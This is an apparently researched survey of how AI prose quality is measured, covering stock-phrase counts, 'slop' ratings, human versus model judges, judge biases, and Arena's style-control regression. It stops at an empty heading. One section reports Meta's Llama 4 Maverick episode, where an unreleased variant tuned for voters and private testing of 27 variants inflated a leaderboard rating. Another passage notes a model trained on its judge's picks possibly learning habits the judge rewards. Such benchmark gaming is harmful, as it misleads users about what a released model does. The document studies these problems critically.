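Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards correct answers that use few tokens, whether or not a person can follow them. They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence, with a reward for a correct sentence and a small penalty for every token. The model could express each event in two ways, such as "the book that the professor wrote" or "the book the professor wrote".

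Three runs with no length penalty, and nothing to keep the model near its original behaviour, ended with no consistent preference. With any length penalty, every such run settled on the shorter form, dropping "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people choose between the two forms according to context. The trained model also dropped "that" after "sure" and "so", where it had received no training to do so. Of four less closely related constructions, only one shifted, towards "the old house's roof" and away from "the roof of the old house". A second set of runs, which penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, showed a more gradual change.

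This gives some support to Jared Friedman's argument that rewards for code damage a model's prose. It shows that a penalty on length can change grammar without anyone asking for terse writing. It doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models under similar pressure, and Clark and colleagues note that human raters have tended to push models towards longer answers.

### From counts to "slop"

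Readers often call bad AI writing "slop", and researchers have tried to measure it. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and philosophers, what they meant by the word, and sorted the answers into seven problems: low density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, judged whether each was slop, and highlighted the faulty passages. People wrote some of the articles, and models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, wrote the other articles and all the answers.

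The editors often highlighted the same passages in the articles. Between 64% and 80% of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. They agreed much less on whether a whole text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Slop was the minority label, which lowers kappa, but a measure less sensitive to this was still only 0.07 to 0.21.

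Each of the seven problems made an editor more likely to call a text slop, and irrelevance was the strongest predictor. Tone and coherence mattered in the news articles, while factual errors and poor structure mattered in the short answers. So "slop" covers a good deal of substance as well as style, and a model could still write slop without any of the stylistic signs.

Automatic counts predicted the editors' verdicts poorly. The best set of features, which described only sentence structure, ranked a random slop text above a random acceptable one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

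Roongta and colleagues, who work at the start-up Slashy, measured a narrower set of features that a program can count. They gave 112 writing tasks, covering email, essays, social posts and workplace chat, to 18 models, most of them current in mid-2026, and repeated each task up to ten times. Their score combines excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and 17 stock constructions.

The measure of repeated openings is useful because it captures repetition across answers. For each task, it is the share of answers that begin with the most common five words, rescaled so that ten different openings score 0. If seven answers in ten begin with the same five words, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 67 out of 100. Claude Fable 5 averaged 65.8 and Mistral Large 91.2. Removing headings and greetings such as "Hi Carol" lowered the scores by less than nine points.

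The overall ranking is much less useful. Kimi K2.6 ranked cleanest and Mistral Large sloppiest, but the authors chose the weights themselves, and none of the 500 other sets of weights they tried reproduced the full order. Visitors to their website voted on which of two texts was sloppier, but the votes were too few and noisy to confirm or refute the ranking.

### What a count depends on

The choice of human sample can create a difference or hide one. The models in *SlopBench* averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the human emails and tweets contained none. But the emails came from the collapsed energy company Enron and the tweets date from around 2009, so old typing habits may explain part of the gap. Em dashes are common in journalism, and Gude and colleagues found that GPT-4o used very few in its news paragraphs. A model with a moderate rate could therefore use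 more em dashes than the Enron emails but fewer than newspaper articles.

Newer human samples have the opposite problem, because models may have helped to write them. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of model-associated vocabulary by the end of 2025. A tester who uses such papers as the human baseline will partly be comparing models with models, and will underestimate how much model writing differs from human writing.

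A count also doesn't show whether a feature suits its context. In the study by Reinhart and colleagues, "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, and they point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in other genres. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) notes that deliberate repetition can add weight to a passage, though a program would count it like any other repetition. Clark and colleagues include "mirrors" and "cushions" in their list of nouns used as verbs, but most readers wouldn't notice either. A tester should therefore report rates by genre and read a random sample of the hits before treating a high rate as a fault.

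Finally, lists of tells go out of date. In *SlopBench*, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did, although "tapestry" had been one of GPT-4o's most overused words two years earlier. A tester with a list from 2024 would have recorded a large improvement while the models went on opening answer after answer in the same way. Banning words can also lead a model to overuse others, so the software that Paech and colleagues built bans a model's overused phrases, generates fresh text and then searches again. Anyone who counts tells to judge a new model likewise needs to search its output for whatever it now overuses.

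## Rating prose with human readers and model judges

Counting stock phrases can show whether a new model uses fewer of them, but to find out whether people prefer its writing, a tester has to ask readers or use a model judge in their place. Readers often disagree about which prose is good, and model judges agree with readers less often than their wide use suggests.

### Setting up a fair comparison

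Most tests have readers compare pairs of texts written to the same request. The readers must not know who or what wrote each text. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) measured the effect of authorship labels using passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in dozens of styles, and GPT-4's versions of them. In the study, 556 people and 13 models judged the passages with no labels, correct labels and swapped labels. Both groups favoured whichever version was labelled human-written, and the labels swayed the models about 2.5 times as much as the people. Testers therefore have to hide authorship from model judges too.

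Testers also need to control for length. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) paired stories from a Reddit forum and found that the more popular story was longer in 65% of pairs, so a judge could have been right that often by always picking the longer one. Fein and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer story was the more popular one only half the time. A tester commissioning new texts can fix the length in the request.

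The choice of raters can reverse a result, so the tester also has to decide whose opinion counts. Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena. Surge AI, a vendor of human ratings, instead picked people with strong records on its platform in both writing and judging writing. They made over 5,000 blind comparisons on requests as varied as emails to landlords and Beat poetry.

### Professional writers and ordinary readers

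The most detailed evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author.

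The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human passages with AI ones. The writers never judged their own passages. Each person saw two passages and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer in style to the original author.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
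| Better written, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 80% |

These percentages are less dramatic than the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise. For example, they give an odds ratio of 5.42 for general readers judging the quality of the fine-tuned passages. This means that readers preferred the AI passage by about 2.33 to one (70% to 30%), not by more than five to one. The odds ratio is higher because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives 2.33 squared, or about 5.4.

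In a second analysis of the experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the writers preferred human prose to the prompted models' in 82.7% of cases, though the table implies 73%. The figure is higher because the paper counts each pair once, by the majority vote of three writers. If each writer independently has a 73% chance of choosing the human passage, at least two of the three will choose it 82% of the time. Anyone comparing two studies should check whether each counts individual votes or majorities.

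The two groups gave different reasons for their choices. General readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Writers discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and particular images, and were more likely to quote lines as evidence. One general reader complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. But one writer admitted in an interview afterwards to looking "primarily for just readability".

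Writers also disliked prose that software could recognise as a model's. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, and the higher a passage's score, the less likely writers were to choose it. A high score didn't make general readers less likely to choose a passage. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and the writers' dislike. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only 3% of passages, and the link largely disappeared. So removing the features that make text recognisable as a model's may please professional writers but make no difference to general readers.

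The experiment is limited evidence about chat models. Its models date from 2024, and ordinary users don't get a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on a single novelist. The human writers were also imitating other authors, so the experiment doesn't show how writing in their own voices would compare with the models' writing.

Other studies are similarly divided. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tabulates five earlier comparisons of AI and human creative writing. Average readers preferred the AI text in two of them, even when the human authors were leading writers. Literary experts preferred professional writers to a model. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. With that many readers, the votes have very little random error, but the result still depends on which passages the newspaper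 picked. FlowingData (2026), a statistics and charts site, points out that the passages were short and isolated, and predicts that longer ones would favour human writers.

Neither ordinary readers nor professionals have the correct taste, so the choice of judges should depend on the claim being tested. OpenAI's claim that GPT‑5.1 explains things more clearly is about ordinary users, so they should judge it. Readers of fiction should judge a claim that a model writes better fiction, and the tester should say whether those readers were professionals.

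### How far readers agree

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. When the raters judged which passage was better written, kappa among the writers was 0.41 for the prompted models and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among general readers. Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors agreed much less than these writers when they labelled single texts as slop, so professionals may find it easier to agree on a comparison than on a label.

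A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers chose the same passage only about 55% of the time, so one reader's choice is a poor guide to another's. Their votes are still informative when taken together. Nineteen general readers judged each prompted pair, which makes 2,850 votes on quality, and a 57% share of that many votes is well outside what chance would produce.

Disagreement among readers limits how often any judge can agree with a single reader. Suppose every pair of texts splits readers 66 to 34. Two readers chosen at random will agree 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time, about as often as the general readers did. A judge that always picked the text the majority preferred would agree with a single reader only 66% of the time. If the splits vary from pair to pair but average agreement stays at 55%, that judge does no better and may do worse. An accuracy of 65% could therefore be excellent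 if the test compares the judge with single readers, but mediocre if it compares the judge with the majority of a large group.

### Model judges and popular stories

For LitBench, Fein and colleagues took 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post stories in response to prompts, and treated upvotes as readers' preferences. Every story had at least ten upvotes. The preferred story in each pair had to lead by a clear margin and to have been posted later, so that extra time on display couldn't explain its lead.

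Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the off-the-shelf judges (models with no special training for the task), picking the more popular story in 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 and two DeepSeek models scored 70% or 71%, and the two smallest open models scored 58% and 60%. Fein and colleagues then trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, and the best of these reached 78%.

The researchers built two kinds of reward model. The standard kind scores each story separately, while the generative kind reads both stories and writes its verdict as text. The best of each kind did about equally well. When the researchers trained generative models to write out their reasoning before the verdict, accuracy fell to 72%.

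These figures only partly reflect style. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while losing ones were often dry or confusing. The judges' verdicts were also more often correct when their explanations discussed the plot. A judge could score well on LitBench by recognising clever ideas but still not be able to tell which of two explanations of a tax rule reads better.

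The researchers also ran a test on AI writing, in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and the best reward model scored them. Crowd-workers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories from each set, and chose the highest-scoring one 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Fein and colleagues regard the disagreement as room for improvement, but part of it must be disagreement among the crowd-workers, which no judge could remove. Even so, it was reasonable to expect a wider margin between the model's best and worst of 64 stories.

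### When the obvious differences are gone

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to test taste alone. Their WritingPreferenceBench has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, from poetry to product manuals. Twenty models wrote the texts, and the researchers discarded any with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths weren't too far apart.

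Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs. Fourteen off-the-shelf judges averaged 53.9%. Guessing would get 50%.

Three generative reward models did better, with an average accuracy of about 65% across English and Chinese. Ying and colleagues give a headline figure of 81.8% for generative models, but only RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B reached it, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

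Ying and colleagues attribute the advantage to reasoning before the verdict, but their other results give this little support. Among the off-the-shelf judges, reasoning ability barely correlated with accuracy, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English. In LitBench, reasoning made the generative models worse. One small model clearly did well on this benchmark, but nobody has shown that its reasoning was the cause.

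The data also have some problems. The lengths match only loosely, since the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians, 962 and 792, are closer. Scoring a rule that always picks the longer text would be a useful check. Two of the four standard reward models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7% average a little doubtful. Ying and colleagues stress that a model's accuracy varies widely between genres, and one reward model scored only 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But almost all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so they seem to rest on only 11 pairs, and 18.2% would be two correct answers out of 11.

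### Why one benchmark gives 73% and the other 54%

Part of the gap comes from comparing a best score with an average. The ten off-the-shelf judges in LitBench averaged 67%. The best judge in WritingPreferenceBench, Doubao 1.5 Pro, reached 68.7% in English, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% in LitBench. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, helped build WritingPreferenceBench, and an earlier stage of the work used Doubao to write some of the texts. At the low end, o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese. Random guessing would rarely score below 46% on 600 pairs, so o3 tended to prefer the texts annotators liked less.

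Much of the remaining difference between the LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench results comes from the texts. LitBench uses stories written by people, which range from inspired to barely readable, while WritingPreferenceBench uses only competent texts written by models. When LitBench tested its best judge on AI-written stories, that judge also did no better than chance, which agrees with what Ying and colleagues found.

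The two sets of reward models were also trained differently. The LitBench models were trained on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum as the test pairs, while Ying and colleagues used existing reward models built for other purposes, including one for mathematics. The gap between 78% and 52.7% mostly shows that a reward model needs training on the kind of preference it has to predict.

WritingPreferenceBench is the closer match for someone comparing a new chat model with its predecessor, because both models will write grammatically and answer the question, and the tester wants to know which one reads better. Neither study used a current model as a judge, so a tester who uses a newer one should compare its judgments with people's on a sample of the actual texts.

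### Scoring with a rubric

A judge can also score each text separately against a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. A fixed rubric suits some requests badly, because a criterion such as "vivid imagery" is appropriate for a story but not for a contract. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a model to write a new five-criterion rubric for each of its 1,239 requests, which range from legal opinions to advertisements. The judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, with a written reason, and the final score is the average.

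To check the method, five annotators with training in linguistics compared pairs of answers to 300 of the requests. With the tailored rubrics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the annotators 87% of the time and ChatGPT-4o 79%. With one general rubric for all requests, agreement was 65% and 69%. Expert-written rubrics for each field led to even lower agreement, at 59% and 40%, probably because requests within a field vary so much.

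The task behind the 87% figure was easier than LitBench's, where all the figures are far lower. Many requests included source material or specified a format, so one answer could be clearly better because it used the right numbers or followed the template. Agreement on those pairs is mostly about substance.

Averaging scores across criteria can also hide a change of style. Suppose one criterion concerns tone and four concern content. An answer that scores 9 for tone and 7 on everything else averages 7.4, as does one that scores 5 for tone and 8 on everything else. Wu and colleagues therefore report the style criteria separately. All five proprietary models scored between 8.5 and 8.7 on these, so the rubric barely distinguished them.

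High scores may also reflect what a writing model and its judge have in common. To save money, Wu and colleagues trained a small judge from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and it agreed with the annotators 83% of the time. They then trained a writing model from the same Qwen model, using examples that the judge had selected. The judge scored it 8.49, above the 8.37 for Alibaba's much larger Qwen-Max. Training on all the examples gave 8.46, so the selection contributed little. The small model may have learned to write well, or just picked up habits that the judge rewards. It also scored highly on a second benchmark, but that benchmark uses a model judge too.

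Another weakness, according to *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is that a judge giving one overall score weighs the text's many features inconsistently. The paper's method sets explicit weights in a tree that combines small judgements into larger ones. On long Chinese texts, its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with people's scores. They also stayed stable when the researchers altered the texts, while scores from common judging methods did not.

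### Why one story benchmark gave up scores out of ten

Lech Mazur's story benchmark shows what can happen to rubric scores as models improve. Each model writes 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words, and each must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a tone. Originally, seven model judges scored each story on 16 questions about plot, character, originality and the use of the elements, and the benchmark reported the average out of ten.

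In Mazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, the models in 7th to 13th place all scored between 8.07 and 8.22, so close together that a slight change in the judges' habits can reorder them. Mazur has since moved to pairwise comparison, in which judges see two stories with the same required elements and say which is better. A statistical model similar to Bradley-Terry then turns the results into a rating for each model.

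The comparisons separate similar models better, but a model's rating now depends on which other models are in the pool, because the ratings are centred on zero. If three models have ratings of 1, 0 and −1 and a fourth joins at −4, the average becomes −1. Centring the ratings again raises each by one point, so the original three now have 2, 1 and 0, although their stories haven't changed.

Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has frozen its data at a leaderboard from August 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and needs each to have a fixed scale. It says it froze the data because the new ratings lack such a scale, and mixing them with the old scores would confuse a change in the pool of models with a change in ability. This is a serious problem for an index that spans years, but it matters much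 less to someone who only wants to know which of two models writes the better story, because the difference between two ratings doesn't depend on where zero is.

### Biases of model judges

A judge's bias can do more damage than its random mistakes, because more data won't remove it.

Length is the best-known case. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs they hadn't balanced for length, it strongly preferred the longer story, and its accuracy on the length-balanced test levelled off at 70%. Such a judge would probably rate the wordier of two chat models as the better writer. The tester can give both models the same word limit, or report results separately for the pairs in which one model wrote the longer text and the pairs in which the other did.

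Judges can also favour a text because of where it appears. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good texts 60% of the time. If the tester always puts the new model's text first, the new model will seem to win 60% to 40%. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results brings its win rate back to 50%. Fein and colleagues did this with their off-the-shelf judges. The tester should also report how often the verdict changes with the order, because frequent changes mean the judge has no real preference between the texts.

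A judge may also favour its own writing or that of related models. EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*, a test of model judges, has each judge score creative writing by 19 models on 36 criteria. Self-bias is the score a judge gives its own writing minus the score it would be expected to give. Family bias is the same calculation for other models from the judge's developer, as when Claude Opus scores Claude Sonnet. According to EQ-Bench, the bias figures come from small samples, so they are better for spotting bias than for correcting it.

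The usual remedy for judges favouring their own model family is a panel of judges from several developers, in which no judge rates comparisons involving its own family. Even when both models are versions of Claude, a Claude judge may favour the one whose style is closer to its own.

### What an imperfect judge costs

Even a judge with no bias makes a real preference look smaller. Suppose readers prefer model A to model B in 55% of pairs, and a judge picks the readers' choice in 73% of pairs, like the best one in LitBench. Suppose also that its errors are independent of which model wrote the better text. The judge will choose A when A is better and the judge is right, and also when B is better and the judge is wrong:

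0.55 × 0.73 + 0.45 × 0.27 = 0.523

A's lead over an even split is 5 points with the readers' own verdicts but only 2.3 with the judge's, and a smaller lead takes more data to detect. The 95% margin of error for a share near one half is about 0.98 / √n, where n is the number of pairs. To make the margin no larger than the lead, the tester needs about 380 pairs with the readers' verdicts and about 1,800 with the judge's.

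Those are minimum numbers. If the true lead equals the margin of error, the observed lead will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead, the tester needs roughly twice as many pairs, or about 780 with readers and 3,700 with the judge. With a judge that is right only 53.9% of the time, the average in WritingPreferenceBench, the tester would need about 63,000 pairs just to reach the minimum.

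Model judgements are cheap, so a tester may be able to afford thousands. The assumption of independent errors is the weaker point. Suppose the judge likes a habit of model B's, such as longer answers. It is right in 79% of the pairs that B should win but only 68% of those that A should win. Its overall accuracy is still 73%, yet A's share becomes

0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.21 = 0.469

and B appears to be the better writer. Collecting more pairs would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

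A tester can guard against this by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs and measuring the judge's accuracy separately on the pairs where people preferred A and those where they preferred B. If the two accuracies differ, the tester can correct the judge's total. In the example, the judge chooses A in 68% of the pairs A should win and 21% of the others, so a total of 46.9% implies a true share of (0.469 − 0.21) / (0.68 − 0.21), or 55%. A sample large enough to estimate both accuracies well may also provide enough human votes to answer the question without the judge.

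## Removing the effect of style from capability scores

A tester who writes the prompts can give both models the same word limit, but visitors to a public voting site write their own requests, and the answers vary in length and layout. Some sites therefore estimate how much presentation influenced the votes and subtract that effect from each model's score. The calculation is simple, but it is less clear what the adjusted score measures.

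### How Arena collects votes

The best-known site is Arena, first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Its organisers explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that visitors learn which two models answered their request only after voting. Visitors can also pick two models and compare them by name, but only blind votes affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena removes conversations in which visitors try to get a model to identify itself. These accounted for less than 4% of votes in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A regular visitor could still recognise a model by its default voice, which this filter wouldn't catch.

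Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes a sample ranking, from data released in July 2025, with only 63 points between first and tenth place, so the first model would beat the tenth about 59% of the time. A small advantage in presentation can therefore move a model several places.

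### The adjustment step by step

Li and colleagues added style to this calculation in August 2024, when the research group LMSYS ran the site. Their method, called style control, has four steps.

1. Count the tokens, headers, bold passages and list items in both answers.
2. For each feature, divide the difference between the two counts by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33.
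3. Rescale these differences so that the features are comparable, and add them to the Bradley-Terry regression.
4. Find the model strengths and style coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable. The strengths are the adjusted scores.

The chance that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)))

where a and b are the models' strengths, each z is the difference in one feature and each c is that feature's coefficient.

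Suppose models A and B are equally strong, and length is the only style feature considered, without the rescaling. A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 300, so the difference divided by their total is 300/900, or 0.33. If the length coefficient is 0.75, length adds 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.25 to A's log-odds of winning. The formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25)), so A wins about 56% of votes on length alone. That advantage equals about 43 points on the rating scale, or most of the distance between first and tenth place in the July 2025 ranking.

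Suppose A wins 64% of votes with answers of those lengths. The natural logarithm of its odds of winning is 0.575. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.325, which corresponds to a win rate of 58%, the regression's estimate for answers of equal length.

The regression can estimate a length coefficient because a model's answers vary in length. If model A always wrote exactly twice as much as model B, votes comparing the two couldn't alone show whether voters preferred A itself or just longer answers. But A sometimes writes the shorter answer, so the regression can compare A's results when its answer is shorter with its results when its answer is longer.

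### What changed in the 2024 ranking

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the original version of Li and colleagues' post, gives a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-standard-deviation difference in length therefore raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while a one-standard-deviation difference in lists raised it to less than 51%. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

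The adjustment moved some models a long way. These are their places in the overall ranking, with ties, under each version of the control.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
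| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models that had tied for 6th ended up ranked from 4th to 18th. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

Length hasn't always had the largest coefficient. *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller comparison of ten models with 795 votes, found coefficients of 0.29 for list items, 0.22 for bold text and 0.17 for length. An operator therefore has to estimate the coefficients from its own recent votes instead of using another site's.

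### Adding tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emotional expression. The researchers counted emoji and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these features in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect differences in the answers' length and in which models wrote them. In the regression, the tone coefficients were all below 0.05 in absolute value, compared with 0.24 for length. The emoji coefficient was slightly negative and close to zero, so emoji had no visible appeal after controlling for tone and the other features.

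Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users want this, for example when they ask a model to make fun of them.

The tone labels also reflect the content of answers. One sample answer, labelled "very negative", responds to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. It bluntly but correctly says that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. Another, labelled "negative", gets a riddle wrong by saying that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. If negative answers lose votes partly because they are wrong, subtracting the effect of tone removes some of the penalty for those mistakes.

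### Length, formatting and waiting time at Scale AI

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models using votes people cast during ordinary conversations. Scale's chat app occasionally offers a user a second answer from another model and asks which is better. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

Scale controls for length, Markdown (the codes that a chat app displays as headings, lists and bold text) and loading time. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT‑5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for length alone produced the same two changes in rank.

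Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says something unmeasured could also explain the pattern. When Scale controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second to seventh. This adjustment could be unfair to the model, because the extra reasoning takes time and may also improve the answer. Scale found that Claude's reasoning versions beat the ordinary ones on harder requests, which were uncommon.

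The case for controlling for Markdown is better. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the API because Scale hadn't told them to use formatting. A developer could fix that with one line in the system prompt, so the missing formatting is weak evidence about the models' abilities. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth, but with all three controls it was ninth again.

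### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in the arena. It differed from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." The site published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version and changed its policies.

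Meta had also privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a competing developer. The team argues that a company's score will be inflated if it can test many variants and publish only the best result.

This can happen through luck or through selection for taste. If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average. The variants may also differ in tone or layout, and the company can keep the one voters like most. New votes after the release will correct the inflation from luck but not from taste, because voters will still like the winning style.

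Style control removes only the part of that advantage due to the features it measures. The experimental Maverick fell when the researchers added tone and emoji to the style controls, but LMArena's post doesn't give the model's ranks in the text. Without style control, it still ranked ninth in the July 2025 data.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers who enter a model before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model if it isn't. Arena also labels the score preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. Developers may still test several variants privately and choose a system prompt for a public model. A high rating could therefore come partly from a style instruction that API users wouldn't have.

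Tuning a model to voters' tastes isn't necessarily wrong. LMArena has called it "a positive thing" when testing helps developers do this, and a model that people enjoy reading is better in one respect. The problem with Maverick was that the public model wasn't the one voters had liked.

### Benchmarks with model judges

Replacing voters with a model judge doesn't remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) argues that model judges in alignment benchmarks give more weight to style than to substance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variation in scores between systems on public benchmarks with model judges. Length leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the total effect of style could be larger because formatting and tone can also sway a judge.

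Arena's method grew out of an earlier correction for this kind of benchmark. AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare answers with those of a reference model. Dubois and colleagues, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), used a regression to remove the effect of length from its results. As LMSYS explains, they measured length differently from Arena, as

tanh((length of A − length of B) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh is a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1.

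If σ is 300 tokens, AlpacaEval's formula gives 0.76 for answers of 600 and 300 tokens, and also for answers of 3,000 and 2,700. Arena's formula gives 0.33 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second, because 300 extra tokens are a small part of a long answer. AlpacaEval's formula also treats very large gaps almost alike, so a gap of 900 tokens counts nearly as much as one of 3,000. Either formula is defensible, but the adjusted scores depend on which one is used.

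Some benchmarks now control for length. Arena-Hard-v2, which also uses a model judge, includes relative length in its Bradley-Terry regression, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes.

A benchmark designer can also prevent the problem by choosing prompts that specify length and format. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* used such prompts, the correlation between length and score fell from between 0.21 and 0.25 to almost zero. *SocialArena* (2026) reports a similar result for human judges, who compared short role-play answers against detailed criteria and had to justify each choice. They preferred the longer answer only 51% of the time. Public arenas can't choose the prompts without giving up the variety of real requests that makes them valuable.

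### When presentation is part of the quality

Length and formatting often make an answer better, but style control assumes that they influence votes without doing so. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Bold text was associated with better results in requests for explanations, advice and summaries, but not in translations, where there is seldom a reason to emphasise anything. Code blocks were associated with better results in coding requests and worse results in writing requests. The researchers sorted the requests with a rough keyword method, so these results are tentative, but they are consistent with readers rewarding formatting where it helps them.

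*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a draft economics paper based on LMArena votes, also finds that tastes depend on the task. Users liked complex language in answers about mathematics and code but mostly disliked it in practical advice. Caoui counts agreeable tone, readability and formatting as benefits to the user. By that measure, better presentation accounted for 39% of the average user's gain from new models between 2024 and 2025, and greater intelligence for the other 61%. Style control would remove some of that 39% as a distortion. It also uses the same coefficient for a feature in every request, though the same list may help some readers and annoy others.

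### When good answers are also long

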